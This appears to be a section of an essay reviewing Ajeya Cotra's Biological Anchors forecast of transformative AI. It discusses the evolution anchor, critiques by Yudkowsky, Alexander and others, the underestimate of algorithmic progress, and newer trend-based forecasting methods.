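The medians come from Epoch AI's guide, which swaps the short-horizon and long-horizon weights. The dates are arithmetic rather than Cotra's results, and they leave out her limits on algorithmic progress and the wide spread around each median. These omissions help explain why her overall forecast is later than the table suggests. She estimated a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

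### The evolution anchor and the late end

The evolution anchor has a weight of 10%, so it contributes at most ten percentage points to the probability of transformative AI by any given date. Nearly all of its effect comes in the second half of the century, because few people expect anyone to be able to afford 10^41 FLOP before then. Even if all of the anchor's probability moved beyond 2100, the probability of transformative AI this century would fall from 78% to 68%.

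Suppose the right figure were 10^45 FLOP, Erdil's energy-based limit, instead of 10^41. The delay would depend on which trends were still continuing.

| What is still improving | Growth in affordable computation per year | Years to gain a factor of 10^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, algorithms, and budgets that double every two years | 2.5-fold | 10 |
| Prices, algorithms, and budgets that grow at 3% | 1.8-fold | 16 |
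| Algorithms, and budgets that grow at 3% | 1.36-fold | 30 |
| Only budgets, at 3% | 1.03-fold | about 310 |

In the simple calculation, a run worth 10^41 FLOP becomes affordable around 2070, just as prices stop falling. The third row then applies, and a run worth 10^45 FLOP becomes affordable around 2100. If algorithms had also reached their limit by 2070, affording the larger run would take centuries. The same correction that adds ten years under fast growth can therefore move the anchor's date beyond the period the forecast covers, yet it hardly changes the probability for 2040.

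Cotra also used the anchor to support her 90% confidence that one of the six hypotheses would be enough. A run of 10^41 FLOP would be almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. She thought even experts had rarely considered what a run that large could do, and so had little basis for confidently saying it would fail. She could accept a 25% chance that none of the hypotheses was enough, but did not see how anyone could defend 50%.

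Critics who changed the evolution anchor's weight have had little effect on the median. Sempere, who thinks Cotra should have counted the environment, suggests adjusting expectations by between 0.1% and 10%. The 10% is for people who had relied heavily on Cotra's forecast and now expect the evolution anchor to take much longer. Hobbhahn's weight of 3% would move seven percentage points to other hypotheses, so it could change the probability for any date by at most seven points.

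Alexander tried a more drastic change in his 2022 review. He dropped the genome hypothesis and gave the other five 20% each, which doubled the weight of evolution and left no weight for the possibility that none of them was enough. He also assumed smaller budgets, slower economic growth, a slower fall in computing prices and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. With those settings, the evolution anchor and the long-horizon hypothesis both implied that AI would probably not arrive this century.

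### Does evolution's total tell engineers anything?

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in an essay that *Biological Anchors* quotes at length. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and computers use energy. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts seems sensible only because nobody understands how either would produce general intelligence. Evolution is even less like engineering research, so in his view we can't use a count of evolution's operations to estimate how many an engineer would need.

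Yudkowsky cites Moravec's forecast as a warning. In 1988, Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, when he expected computers to match the brain's processing power. Computers reached that power two years early, but this didn't produce human-level AI. Cotra could answer that Moravec left out the computation needed for training, which her method includes. Yudkowsky replies that Moravec didn't know he was leaving this out, and that today's forecasters may be missing something equally important.

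Yudkowsky also objected to assuming that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a task at a steady rate. If it halves every two to three years, the methods of 2006 should be able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. He thought this was plainly false, because AlphaGo depended on ideas that researchers did not have in 2006. A forecast could also be too early if AI needs an idea that nobody finds for a century. But he expected new ideas to make training more like a childhood and less like blind evolution, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

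Shulman replied that the computation available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few orders of magnitude. He thinks hardware growth explains more of the progress than human effort does, partly because researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough computing power to experiment.

Christiano's evidence from chess only partly supports his view. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computation, while modern hardware could have cut that spending by far more than a factor of 1,000. But software matters more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old algorithms could hardly reach it on any computer. In the same discussion, Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm improves with extra computation only up to a point, and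 that better algorithms can use more computation before they reach that point.

Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He argued that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. He would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI kept improving as it used more power and had reached roughly insect-like abilities at an insect's power level, and computation seemed to him to meet similar conditions. He also doubted that a completely new approach was likely to replace deep learning by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs.

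These replies support the neural-network hypotheses more strongly than the evolution anchor. Karnofsky's insect test compares a finished brain with a finished AI system and leaves out the search that produced the brain. Shulman's argument makes it reasonable to expect more computation to bring progress, but it doesn't favor 10^41 FLOP over 10^31. The anchor is easiest to defend against Yudkowsky's objection as a rough upper bound, if one believes that engineers with as much computation as evolution used could do at least as well. That belief still depends on the unsettled questions about luck, the environment and the range of possible designs.

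### Why the forecast came out late

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events in the world. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043.

In February 2026 Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He praised Cotra for expecting the boom in spending on data centres, but thought a date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. He mainly blamed her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while later data from Epoch AI put the figure at about 200%, a threefold improvement.

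Alexander used an analysis by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data in 2025. Available computation had grown 3.6-fold a year. With algorithms improving threefold as well, its effective value had grown 10.7-fold, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold growth in total. (The trends Cotra assumed after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold, so Alexander's figure probably covers a different period or reflects Davidson's version.)

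Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude.

| Growth in effective computation | Years to gain a factor of 10^12 | Arrival, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year, as forecast | 22 | about 2042 |
| 8.3-fold, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 13 | about 2033 |
| 10.7-fold, with all the corrections | 12 | about 2032 |

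This supports his diagnosis, since correcting the algorithms alone removes most of the delay. Crox's own calculation with Davidson's full model gave 2030.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she expected slower progress on a task as broad as transformative AI. Even the original rate is only about 68% a year, far below 200%. Alexander explains that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones where researchers have already found most of the savings.

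Hobbhahn had identified part of the problem earlier. The model was overconfident because it used single values for trends such as algorithmic progress instead of a range of possible rates that could change over time.

The evolution anchor played almost no part in this error. Alexander says that removing every hypothesis except the medium horizon barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest estimates cancel out. He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10^41. Faster growth would, however, mean reaching the anchor sooner. If effective computation kept growing 10.7-fold a year from the 10^23 FLOP of 2020, it would pass 10^41 around 2038 and 10^45 about four years later. Budgets are unlikely to grow that fast for so long, and better algorithms for language models might not reduce the computation needed to simulate an environment.

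### Was it only one wrong number?

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader, found a different weakness, which Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422*. To judge 2020 AI designs against the brain, Cotra had compared human technology with nature in general. Her examples included dialysis machines and kidneys, solar panels and leaves, and the energy efficiency of a V100 chip. Most of these have little to do with the state of AI in 2020, so the same comparison would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040.

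Cotra applied algorithmic progress only from 2020 onwards, so if her starting estimate described the methods of 2000, she left out twenty years of improvement. If the compute required halves every 2.5 years, those twenty years would reduce it by a factor of 256. That would bring the forecast forward by about six years at 2.5-fold annual growth. The same problem affects the evolution anchor, because Cotra used the same comparison to adjust it.

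Another critic thinks the retrospective is too generous. Errors in a rough estimate tend to cancel when each number is off by about a factor of two, but not when one of the numbers has no connection to the answer. Nobody would trust the middle of an economist's forecast just because the extremes, the end of the world and a gift of alien technology, balanced. The critic thinks that getting nearly all the computation from nematodes should have been a sign that the method had gone wrong.

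The comparison is unfair to the medium-horizon estimate, which doesn't depend on worms. But the critic is right that the extreme estimates cancelling out is not evidence for either one. Cotra's median would have been almost the same if she had set the evolution anchor at 10^60 FLOP, so the fact that her median looks reasonable doesn't support 10^41.

Alexander and the critic also disagree about whether AI has changed in the way Yudkowsky expected. Around 2024, developers began to get much better results by running models longer on each answer. Alexander sees this as a modest change that does not explain the forecast's error, while the critic sees it as the kind of new method that Cotra's trends could not capture. Yudkowsky's predictions are hard to score because he deliberately gave no probabilities by year. His clearest public commitment was a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030.

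Some readers suspect that social pressure shaped Cotra's forecast, and that if she had used a different figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date seemed respectable again. Her median was 32 years away, close to the 30 years that AI forecasters are often said to favour. Alexander took the suggestion seriously but found it less convincing after learning that Cotra had found only one recent study of algorithmic progress to work from. All these judgements are provisional because they compare an old forecast with newer forecasts, not with the arrival of transformative AI.

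### What forecasters use now

Recent forecasts rely more on measured trends in AI systems. One is growth in effective computation, which Crox's update uses. Another is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which the organisation METR measures by how long each task would take a skilled person. In February 2026 Alexander wrote that the best systems had reached tasks of several hours and were close to tasks of one day. The AI Futures team, another forecasting group, guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months.

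METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training. A model trained mostly on short pieces of text might still complete tasks that take a person hours, and Cotra allowed for this when she suggested that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer ones. So METR's results haven't ruled out the short-horizon hypothesis, and Alexander treats the two horizons as the same when he says they have.

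The newer methods don't require an estimate of what evolution did, but they do require assumptions about which tasks matter and how long a trend will last. Some forecasters still compare required with affordable computation, as Cotra did, but replace her biological estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo reportedly did this for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development. Davidson built his model on Cotra's, so it is closer to hers, but none of the current forecasts that Alexander discusses relies on the evolutionary total for its main predicted date.
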